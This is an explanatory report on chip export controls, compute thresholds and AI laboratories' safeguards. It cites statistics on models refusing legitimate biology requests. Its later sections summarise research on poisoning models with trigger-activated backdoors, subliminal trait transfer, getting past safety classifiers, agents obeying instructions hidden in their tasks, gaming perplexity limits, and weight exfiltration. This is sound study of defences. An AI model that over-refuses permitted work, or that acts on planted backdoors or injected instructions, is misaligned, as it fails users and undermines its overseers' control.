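Chip limits have probably slowed Chinese developers, though nobody has shown by how much. A government that limits a rival's chips cannot see what the rival would have built with more of them, so it cannot test its limits the way an office can test its reviewers by planting errors in letters. Instead, it uses compute, which it can count, as a proxy for capability. The compute used to train a single model is a less reliable proxy for what that model can do, and it is becoming even less reliable.

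### How chip controls work

The United States decides which AI chips to control mainly by how fast they calculate. Its usual measure is *total processing performance* (TPP), which is how many trillions of operations a chip can perform per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip for training and running AI models, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800.

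A company that wants to send a controlled chip to China must apply for a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department. Officials may consider each application on its merits or apply a "presumption of denial", under which they normally refuse. The rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. A seller may also need a licence because of who the buyer is or what the buyer plans to do, either because the buyer is on a list of companies that worry the US government or because the seller knows the buyer plans a restricted use.

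The US policy on exporting H200 chips to China shows how much checking a limit on inputs can involve. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider sales to China case by case if a chip's total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory speed is below a set limit. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips before they leave the country. Shipments to China may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers. The Chinese buyer must also screen anyone who uses the chips over the internet, but American officials have little chance to check this screening because it happens in Chinese data centres.

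### The rules since October 2022

Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to fit just under the limits. After the first controls, it slowed the links between its chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the modified versions in China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). DeepSeek used one of them, the H800, for a language model. A year after the first controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap by basing the limits on a chip's total performance and its performance per unit of area.

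| Date | Change in US rules | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| **October 2022** | Controls on Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips and on chip-making equipment | Nvidia sells China the A800 and H800 |
| **October 2023** | Controls on the A800 and H800 | Nvidia designs the H20 for China |
| **December 2024** | Controls on fast memory and more chip-making equipment | China reportedly presses for looser rules on memory |
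| **January 2025** | The "AI Diffusion Rule" proposes licences for much of the world | The new administration says in May that it will not enforce the rule |
| **August 2025** | Approval of H20 sales, with 15 per cent of the proceeds going to the US government | Beijing raises security concerns about the chip |
| **January 2026** | Case-by-case review for the H200 | Washington approves ten Chinese buyers, but Beijing restricts imports |
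| **November 2026** | Licences for chips in data centres that rent a lot of compute to Chinese companies, and for sales to five more countries | Data centres already renting to them have until February 2027 to get a licence |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the January 2025 rule, would also have controlled the unpublished weights of some advanced models. The November 2026 rule formally removed that control. American policy has loosened in some places and tightened in others. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes mixed signals in January 2026 alone, when the government reopened H200 sales while Congress was discussing limits on rented compute.

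Beijing also decides how many chips reach China. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026, from Reuters) says that about 600,000 H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, but then said it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why. Comparisons of Chinese models before and after an American rule therefore also measure the effect of Chinese policy.

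### How a compute threshold works

Domestic laws set thresholds for the total number of operations in a training run rather than for the speed of the chips. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Act allows developers to train such a model, but they must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

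A developer can estimate the total before training starts:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

A *token* is a word or part of a word. Each token takes about two operations per weight on its way through the network, a multiplication and an addition. The training program then needs about four more per weight to work out how to correct the network. A model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens takes about

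6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations,

which is more than three times the EU threshold.

Chips rarely run at full speed throughout training. At an average of 40 per cent of full speed, 10,000 H200s could train this model in about 105 days. AsiaOne reports that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong could in principle train it in under two days. American controls have therefore not prevented Chinese companies from training models above the EU threshold. At most, the controls limit how many such models the companies can train, how many experiments they can run first, and how far above the threshold they can go.

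Regulators also rely on developers to report how much computing power they use. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all done this with no independent technical means of checking the figures. A cloud company could confirm a customer's total without seeing the data or the model, but a developer that uses its own chips has no outside company that can do this.

Which operations to count is also debatable. The AI Act suggests including fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, would leave it out because it usually takes only about 1 per cent as much compute as the main training run and other companies may repeat it many times. Yet they cite estimates that improvements made after the main run can raise capability as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute would. Leaving out fine-tuning can therefore miss a large part of what makes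 a model capable, though including it barely changes the total.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Smuggling weakens limits on chips, but it doesn't make compute less important, because buyers still need the chips. The research company SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At Sastry and colleagues' ratio of 25 megawatts per 20,000 chips, that would be about 1.2 million chips, or fewer if many are newer models that draw more power. This is one company's estimate of a trade that people try to hide, so it could be far off. But even a tenth as many chips would be enough for several large training runs.

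The US government evidently thinks that chips are diverted through third countries. Its November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and cites the risk of diversion. The rule exempts qualifying American companies in those countries, but sellers must report transactions with them.

A Chinese company could also rent restricted chips abroad without smuggling anything. Wise's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* explains that at the start of 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security did not treat cloud computing as an export. In January, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to let the bureau regulate it. In November, the bureau issued its own rule. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the aim is to stop companies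 from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipments.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that sellers need a licence for chips they know will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. That is about 760 H200s, which at 40 per cent of full speed could perform about 2.6 × 10^24 operations in 100 days, roughly a quarter of the EU threshold. Data centres that share work as a single system count together, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting one cluster between two buildings. A customer might still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected companies, but training one model across them would be slower and harder.

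The rule seems to have affected business immediately. AIAIAI.FYI reports that, by SemiAnalysis's count, companies have since delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business. SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese laboratories may move training to China and run finished models abroad. It is too early to say whether their models will get worse.

### Cheaper training and more computing at use

Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that about every eight months, better methods halve the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in predicting text. At that rate, a result that takes 10^25 operations today would take about 4.4 × 10^23 in three years, less than a twentieth as many.

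Limits on chips do little to stop people from inventing such methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an investigation of the innovations behind DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. Developers had come up with about half of these innovations using less computing power than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, or around 10^21 operations, which is one ten-thousandth of the EU threshold. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a laboratory with few chips will find it harder to tell which of its ideas are good. Some of the most valuable innovations also bring their full benefit only at large scale.

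Developers can also use more compute after training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers immediately might need only 10^24 in one that makes many attempts or reasons for longer. Suppose a model solves one programming problem in five, and software can test each solution. If its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.8^20, or about 99 per cent, without further training. The method works less well where right answers are hard to tell from wrong ones.

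None of the thresholds that Ansari compares counts the compute used to run a model. Limits on chips restrict that compute too, because 20 attempts need about 20 times as much compute as one. Models that think for longer therefore make training thresholds less effective but chips more valuable. A Chinese company might be able to train an excellent model but not to run it for hundreds of millions of customers.

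### Distillation and the September advisory

Distillation lets a developer benefit from someone else's training run. If an American laboratory uses 10^26 operations to train a model and a rival uses 10^24 to train another on that model's answers, only the 10^24 count towards the rival's total. The rival also does not have to buy the chips for the larger run.

In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using it to build competing models. *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that analysts did not think distillation alone explained China's progress, and that Chinese laboratories were also more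 efficient.

Officials and developers disagree about how much of China's AI progress comes from distillation. According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), one unnamed US official said Washington saw it as the main reason Chinese models had caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, and in July Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique. Neither account includes a measurement of distillation's effect, and each side has reasons to prefer its own. American officials can defend chip limits by arguing that China caught up through copying, while Chinese developers want credit for their engineering.

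Distillation is also easier to interrupt than the spread of ideas. In *美国大模型为何再度领先*, an article on why American models are pulling ahead again, the Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026) argues that American companies are trying to restrict distillation. If they succeed, their rivals would have to rely more on their own data, methods and compute, so each chip the United States withholds would matter more.

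### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. They recommend using it only as a first filter, to decide which developers must notify the government and test their models. The test results should then determine most of the safeguards. Compute suits this purpose because developers can easily estimate it before training, and because cutting it usually makes the model less capable. Capability tests measure danger better, but nobody can run them until the model exists.

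Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, criticised compute thresholds in 2024 as shortsighted. In Ansari's summary, she argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and that more compute does not always mean more risk. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the limited role thresholds play in actual laws. The AI Act does mostly use its threshold as they recommend.

Their reply deals better with false alarms than with misses. A harmless model that crosses the threshold only causes its developer to run some unnecessary tests, but nobody may test a dangerous model that stays below it. Efficient training, distillation and the use of computing power when a model runs all make it more likely that a dangerous model will stay below the threshold. The AI Act reduces the problem by allowing the Commission to designate smaller models as risky, but the Commission must first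 find out about them.

Lowering the threshold would catch more of these models, but as compute gets cheaper, even a fixed threshold covers more small developers, so Heim and Koessler see arguments for moving it in either direction. In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) advise the EU to reconsider the role of thresholds altogether, because distillation and small specialised models may soon make them a poor guide to risk. They would rather have companies share information about incidents after release. Amazon and Microsoft supported their project. Information about incidents is useful, but it arrives too late to replace a filter meant to work before release.

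### The gap between American and Chinese models

If chip limits work, Chinese models should lag behind American ones. They do, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the test. In June 2026, Chinese models were 6 per cent behind on Bloomberg Intelligence's measure, according to ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). That was the smallest gap Bloomberg Intelligence had recorded, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 per cent.

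By early December the gap between American and Chinese models looked much larger. 祁 reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, or 28 per cent less, and ranked twelfth. Artificial Analysis had changed its index in late October, adding more real software engineering, scientific research and private questions. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth on the old version, which suggests that much of its fall came from the change of test.

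Qi thinks the new index is a better measure because it includes the long, difficult tasks that people now want AI to do. Its questions are also private, which makes it harder for developers to train on the answers. If the index is better, the near-parity of the summer was partly an illusion, and Chinese models were better at familiar tests than at unfamiliar work. Either distillation or a shortage of compute for the later stages of training could produce this pattern. A benchmark score is a proxy for capability, so governments that watch the gap should check what the test contains before crediting or blaming their chip policy.

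Chinese developers have said that a lack of compute holds them back. In 2024, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3.2 model (2025) attributes the model's narrower knowledge of the world to its use of less training compute than the leading closed models. A company might exaggerate a chip shortage to excuse a weak product, but the report's explanation is specific and fits the scaling laws.

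Beijing's refusal to let in hundreds of thousands of H200s is weak evidence that China does not need them. AsiaOne attributes the restrictions to Beijing's wish to depend less on American technology, and says that Chinese companies face growing demand for computing power. The companies probably want the chips more than their government does. The Congressional Research Service notes the objection that export controls encourage China to build its own chip industry, although Beijing had adopted that goal by 2014, before most of the controls existed.

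Supporters of the controls, such as the former US official Feith (2026) in Senate testimony, argue that they preserve America's technological and security advantages. The evidence is consistent with a modest version of this claim, since Chinese companies have less compute than they want and their best models trail the American ones. But this does not show that a lack of chips caused the gap. American laboratories may also have pulled ahead because, as 祁 suggests, their models now help to develop the next ones. Chips could still matter in that case, because using AI for research also takes a lot of compute.

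### Testing a rival's finished models

A government can also test what a foreign model does. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the US Commerce Department, published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow harmful instructions that an attacker had hidden in their tasks.

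These models are now old, but the method could show directly whether a Chinese model has a dangerous ability, however little compute its developer used. It works best for models whose weights are public, since testers can run them on their own machines. Testers cannot evaluate a laboratory's strongest model if the laboratory keeps it secret. Evaluating foreign models can help a state decide which ones its agencies should use and which attacks to prepare for, but it cannot stop a published model from spreading. The department that runs the export controls has a stake in the results, so it helps if other people can repeat the tests.

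Checking how buyers use exported chips is harder because it requires cooperation inside China. The Congressional Research Service notes that American officials have had difficulty inspecting licensed users there. Ansari points out that export controls rely on governments being able to track chips after the sale and detect diversion, but do not give them the means to do so. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that if someone could verify how buyers used exported chips, the United States might replace some of its sweeping bans, and companies could then sell more chips for harmless uses.

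### Checking an agreement between states

Baker and colleagues also consider what rival states would need if they agreed on common rules for AI, such as testing every powerful model before releasing it. Each would have to confirm four things about the others:

1. The models and outputs they declare really came from the computations they declare.
2. Those models have the required properties, such as acceptable test results.
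3. Known data centres have not also been doing undeclared work.
4. Nobody has a large hidden data centre.

The first two check what developers admit to, and the others look for what they leave out. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways, or "layers", of doing all this:

| Layer | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| **Security features in chips** | Chips keep records of their work for confidential analysis | States may distrust the chip's maker, and insecure chips may need replacing |
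| **Network taps** | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| **Power meters and other sensors** | Inspectors repeat samples of the declared work and check that it accounts for all the power used | Several technical problems remain unsolved |
| **Whistleblowers** | Staff report violations through protected channels | Loyal staff may keep quiet |
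| **Interviews** | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | People may lie successfully |
| **National intelligence** | Spies and intercepted messages reveal secret projects | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

States could start using the last three soon, because they need no new technology. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until research on those layers advances substantially. Ansari's review of 20 mechanisms built into hardware similarly finds that those most useful for treaties are the least developed. An agreement made now would therefore depend mostly on informants and spies.

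*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a newer design for a network tap that might protect secrets. The tap would record a *hash*, or short digital fingerprint, of everything that enters or leaves a data centre. The hash does not reveal the data, but it would no longer match if the operator later changed the data. An inspector can choose records at random and require the operator to submit the originals to a secure facility, which checks them without showing them to the inspector.

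If the operator had misreported one record in 1,000, checking 3,200 random records would have about a 96 per cent chance (1 − 0.999^3,200) of revealing it, however many records there are. But the design assumes that somebody physically guards the site against hidden cables and transmitters, and it does not detect undeclared data centres.

Scher argues that a treaty to halt the most advanced AI would also have to restrict research, because better algorithms could otherwise make up for fewer chips. He lists 28 ways to help enforce such restrictions. They include paying whistleblowers, having AI tools search a laboratory's code for banned methods, and stationing full-time inspectors in laboratories, as the United States has done at nuclear power plants since 1978. He also suggests short-notice searches like those the Chemical Weapons Convention permits, although no country has ever requested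 one under the convention.

Monitoring researchers is feasible partly because few people can do this research, perhaps tens of thousands worldwide. As AI systems take over more of the work, inspectors will have to look for software that anyone can copy. Scher therefore also considers restricting which models people may run and monitoring the models' outputs for banned research. His proposals combine limits on inputs with checks on outputs because either alone can be evaded, but they would require far more surveillance of scientists than a limit on chips would.

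### The proposal to limit perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits based on a model's performance. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), laboratories would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits would change over time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested tracking progress by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

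To calculate perplexity, a tester gives the model a text and records the probability p it assigned to each actual next token. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the average of −ln p. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, and one that gave each a probability of one in two would have a perplexity of 2. A lower perplexity means better prediction. L is essentially the prediction error in the scaling law that Google DeepMind published, so the proposal would measure the combined result of compute, data and better methods, and a developer could not avoid the limit merely by training more efficiently.

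Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, who helped discover scaling laws, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that limiting perplexity would push laboratories towards more *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and the training program rewards success. Such practice can make a model much better at writing software without improving its predictions of ordinary text.

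A developer could game the measure by adding software that changes the model's output probabilities. If the model gives the right token a probability of 0.5, the software could reduce this to 0.25 and spread the difference over many wrong tokens. The right token would still be the most likely, but the model's perplexity would rise from 2 to 4. An auditor with access to the weights could look for such tricks. Laboratories would also have to agree on a text that none of them had trained on.

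Despite Kaplan's objections, perplexity could still be one of several measures. But a limit based on perplexity alone would have the same weakness as compute thresholds, because developers would have a reason to improve their models in ways that perplexity doesn't measure.

### What would settle the dispute

Governments and researchers could learn much more about whether limits on chips and compute work by doing four things:

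1. **Measure the delay in months.** Testers could keep a set of private tasks unchanged for several years and record how long Chinese models take to match each American result. A gap in per cent depends on how the test awards points, as the change in the Artificial Analysis index showed.
2. **Follow the November rule.** Data centres that already rent a lot of compute to Chinese companies must get a licence or stop by 17 February 2027. If rented chips matter, companies that depended on them should fall behind those that trained in China. Researchers would need to allow for other changes, such as American efforts to block distillation.
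3. **Put a price on distillation.** A laboratory could train two models in the same way, but give one of them a stronger model's answers, and then test both on unfamiliar tasks. It could increase the other model's training compute until it did equally well. If that took four times as much, distillation would have been worth a fourfold increase in compute in that experiment.
4. **Look below the threshold.** Each year, regulators could test a random sample of models trained with less than 10^25 operations alongside those above it. If the smaller models could often do the same dangerous things, the threshold would no longer be an adequate first filter.

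The second test depends on knowing which companies rented chips and how many they rented. The US government can learn some of this from licence applications, and it could publish totals without naming customers. An American laboratory could run the third test on its own models without cooperation from China.

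## Do filters and access limits work inside AI laboratories?

Filters and access limits make misuse slower and harder, but they seldom rule it out. A laboratory has far more control over its own models than a government has over a rival's, because it chooses the training data, sees the prompts and answers, and decides who can reach the weights. But some of the people trying to misuse its models study these controls to defeat them, unlike the staff in Eindhoven who uploaded files to chatbots and probably meant no harm.

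### Leaving a subject out of the training data

A model never trained on text about biological weapons may be unable to help anyone build one. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this idea by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on all the text and others on versions without documents on certain topics in biology. They used multiple-choice questions about related but fairly harmless facts as a proxy for knowledge of weapons.

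The filter had two stages:

1. A program searched each document for words on a list, such as "pathogen". It kept any document with fewer than two of them, which was more than 90 per cent of the total.
2. A small classifier read the remaining documents and removed those that seemed to be about the unwanted topics.

The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document the word list had flagged, which was 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main training phase and 9.4 per cent in a later one. The classifier would have kept nearly half of the documents flagged in the later phase, so the strict filter probably discarded a lot of ordinary science. Even so, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on subjects outside biology. The two-stage filter used less than 1 per cent of the compute needed to train a model.

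O'Brien and colleagues then tried to train the missing knowledge back into the filtered models, as someone who downloaded the weights might. The models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas safeguards added after training have usually failed within a few hundred steps. But the 10,000 steps took only about 17 hours on two H200 chips, and the researchers acknowledge that this is not a very large amount of retraining. They think obtaining good training text would be harder. The collection they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous material would probably cost more.

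The filtered models still did well on the questions when the researchers gave them a scientific abstract that contained the answer. A model that can search the web may therefore find and use what its developer removed. O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone with the same search tool could find the information without the model's help. This reply seems weaker when the information is easy to find but hard to understand, because chatbots are good at explaining things.

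A developer that keeps the weights private can control what the model is given during use as well as what it is trained on. It could give only trusted biologists access to a database of the material filtered out of training. A developer that publishes the weights gives up this control and has to rely on the filter alone.

Filtering may become more effective as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge, another harmless proxy. They filtered individual tokens so that a model could still learn from the rest of a page. This removed as much medical ability as deleting whole documents, but harmed other abilities less. Their largest filtered model was about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute.

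*DETER* (2026) compares filtering with suppression, a method that pushes a model away from learning the unwanted text. Filtering caught up with suppression earlier in a model with about a billion weights than in one half that size, which suggests that combining the two methods may be worthwhile. But the paper cautions that experiments on medical knowledge in small models do not show what would happen with hazardous abilities or larger models. The same caution applies to *Deep Ignorance*, whose models were far weaker than today's best.

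Filtering also seems to work better at keeping facts out of a model than at preventing bad habits. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, while a model can pick up rudeness, or a willingness to obey harmful requests, from almost anywhere.

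### Poisoned documents

A filter that removes knowledge can tolerate some mistakes. Rathi and Radford found that theirs could still work with partly wrong labels if the model trained with enough compute. A filter against *data poisoning*, in which someone plants documents to give a model a hidden behaviour, can tolerate far fewer.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to make the model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase. At every size, 250 documents were enough, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens. Earlier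 studies had assumed that an attacker needed to poison a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made larger models harder to poison.

If someone plants 10,000 such documents, a filter that removes 97 per cent of them leaves 300, which would have been enough in this experiment, while one that removes 99 per cent leaves 100, which was too few. A laboratory does not know how many documents an attacker has planted, so it cannot tell whether either filter is good enough.

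Gibberish is more of a nuisance than a danger, but Souly and colleagues also retrained a finished model on poisoned examples that taught it to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data.

Later training may weaken the effects of poisoned data. In another of their experiments, which made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly reduced the effect. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested whether planted comments could make models favour one answer over another. After ordinary post-training, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40 per cent of the effect, while models with 709 million or more kept less than 15 per cent. But *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports hidden behaviours in AI agents that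 survived clean post-training, and concludes that filters would have to catch nearly every poisoned document. These results are compatible, since a slight preference may be easier to remove than a fixed response to a rare trigger.

### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

Even a filter that reads every document perfectly can miss something that is not in the words. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, explain how the experiment works:

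1. The researchers tell a "teacher" model to love cats and then ask it to continue lists of numbers.
2. They delete every answer that contains anything except properly formatted numbers.
3. They train a "student" model on the numbers that remain.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, and it sometimes says cats.

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that the filter in the original experiment was quite strict, removing 23 to 38 per cent of the data. Someone who read the remaining lists would have found only numbers.

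Later experiments extended the effect beyond favourite animals. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a student model can also acquire a backdoor, become better at counting letters, or develop a tendency to cheat on tasks. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a model learned traits from accurate paraphrases of ordinary text, but only two of the five traits transferred strongly.

Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. They first trained students with LoRA, a method that uses less computing power by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of additional ones. In one case, the student mentioned wolves in about 50 per cent of its answers, up from 9 per cent before training. When they left out the standard opening instruction used in training, the figure fell to 13 per cent. When they trained all the weights instead, the effect disappeared.

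A laboratory that trains its models in full may therefore face less risk. But *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* cites later work in which a trait passed between models of different designs through ordinary language, so dismissing the effect altogether would be risky. A technical defence may also be possible, since *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method that identified and blocked hidden traits without making the student model worse at its task.

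A laboratory that wants to keep a subject out of its model can check each document's content. To keep out poisoned data or hidden traits, it also needs to know where the document came from. It could record which person, website or model produced each batch of data, and refuse batches from sources it does not trust. This is harder for text from the open web than for text written by the laboratory's own models. Companies that rely on distillation also have reason to be careful, because they may acquire hidden traits from another company's model along with its skills.

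### Screening prompts and answers

A laboratory can also screen what people ask a finished model and what it replies. A prompt classifier can stop a request before the model uses any compute on it, but it has to assess the risk without seeing the answer. A question about a bacterium may lead to a textbook paragraph or to something dangerous. An answer classifier can check the actual text, but users like to see an answer as the model writes it, so the classifier has to work as fast as the model writes and stop it before it reveals too much.

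Anthropic combined the two in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Its researchers wrote a "constitution" listing kinds of content to block and kinds to allow, had AI models generate examples of each, and trained classifiers on them. Including the list of harmless topics made the system over 40 per cent more robust, probably because the classifiers learned the boundary between harmful and harmless content more precisely.

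Classifiers made an AI model much harder to misuse, but a determined expert could still get past them. In automated tests with 10,000 prompts designed to defeat safeguards, the model gave harmful help in 86 per cent of cases without the classifiers and 4.4 per cent with them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate for real customers' requests by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7 per cent more compute. In a public demonstration in February 2025, four of the people who tried to defeat the system succeeded on all eight test questions.

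In January 2026, Anthropic described a successor, Constitutional Classifiers++. Its main classifier reads the prompt and the answer together, because some answers make sense only in context. "Yes, the second one" could be advice about wine or about explosives. A classifier that needs little compute screens every exchange first and passes only suspicious ones to a second classifier that needs more. This takes about a fortieth of the compute needed to run the second classifier on every exchange. The new system refused only 0.05 per cent of real traffic, and it withstood most attempts during 1,700 hours of expert testing.

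A service that handles 10 million requests a day would refuse 38,000 of them at a rate of 0.38 per cent, and 5,000 at 0.05 per cent. Nearly all of the people refused presumably had a legitimate reason to ask.

A filter's average refusal rate across all requests can also hide how often it obstructs people who work on sensitive subjects. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested models on screening biological sequences for hazards. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 83 per cent of the toxins and 38 per cent of the harmless sequences, while Claude Haiku 4.5 refused almost nothing in either group. These refusals came from the models themselves rather than a separate classifier, but the difference may not matter to a biologist whose request is refused. If biologists send one request in 1,000, a filter could refuse 38 per cent of their requests and add less than 0.04 percentage points to the overall refusal rate.

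*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are some models for which no efficient filter can catch every harmful prompt, and some settings in which none can catch every harmful answer. A laboratory can still use filters to make misuse rarer, but it should not rely on them alone where a single case of misuse would be disastrous.

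Anthropic's results do not clearly favor screening prompts or screening answers. Screening prompts saves compute, and screening answers addresses what the model actually wrote, but the later system did better partly because it judged prompts and answers together.

### Who can reach the weights

Classifiers protect a model only while it runs on the laboratory's own computers. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the classifiers. Laboratories therefore limit which people and programs can access the weights and what each can do with them.

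Limiting how many people can access a model's weights reduces the risk of theft. Suppose that in any year, each person with access has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stealing the weights or losing their password to someone who will. If 1,000 people have access, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63 per cent. If 50 people have access, it is about 5 per cent. If two of those 50 must approve every copy, a thief needs two failures, and the chance falls to about 0.1 per cent. The 1 in 1,000 figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that failures are independent. A thief who broke into the system that stores everyone's passwords could get around the two-person rule with that single breach.

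A badly designed access limit can also stop legitimate work. On 12 June 2026, the US government barred all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic said it could not practically enforce a rule based on nationality and disabled both models worldwide, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached almost all NSA classified systems*. (The breach in the headline happened during an authorised test in a simulated setting.)

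The order even affected the government's own security work. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that some analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, lost access to Mythos. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* quotes Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who objected that barring foreign nationals was essentially the same as stopping a company's AI research. The article adds that some people in China still access Claude despite Anthropic's restrictions there.

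The dispute began partly with doubts about filters. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Amazon was mainly concerned about a way to bypass the models' safeguards. The security expert Alex Stamos, who had spoken to technical staff involved, said the problem did not appear to be unique to Anthropic. If so, banning two models could not solve it, however well Anthropic enforced the ban.

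### Slowing down a thief

A cap on outgoing data can slow down a thief whom the access list has failed to stop. Model weights take up a lot of space, while most of what a laboratory needs to send out, such as answers to customers, is small. A model with 500 billion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up 10^12 bytes, or 1 terabyte. If the computers that hold it can send out only 1 megabyte (10^6 bytes) per second, the time needed to copy it is:

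10^12 ÷ 10^6 = 1,000,000 seconds

1,000,000 ÷ 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 11.6 days

The cap works without anyone understanding the model or reading the data. It only slows the theft, giving security staff 11.6 days to notice an unusual stream of data and cut it off. If they would take a month to notice, the cap is too loose. A smaller model of 100 gigabytes could be copied out in about 28 hours at the same rate.

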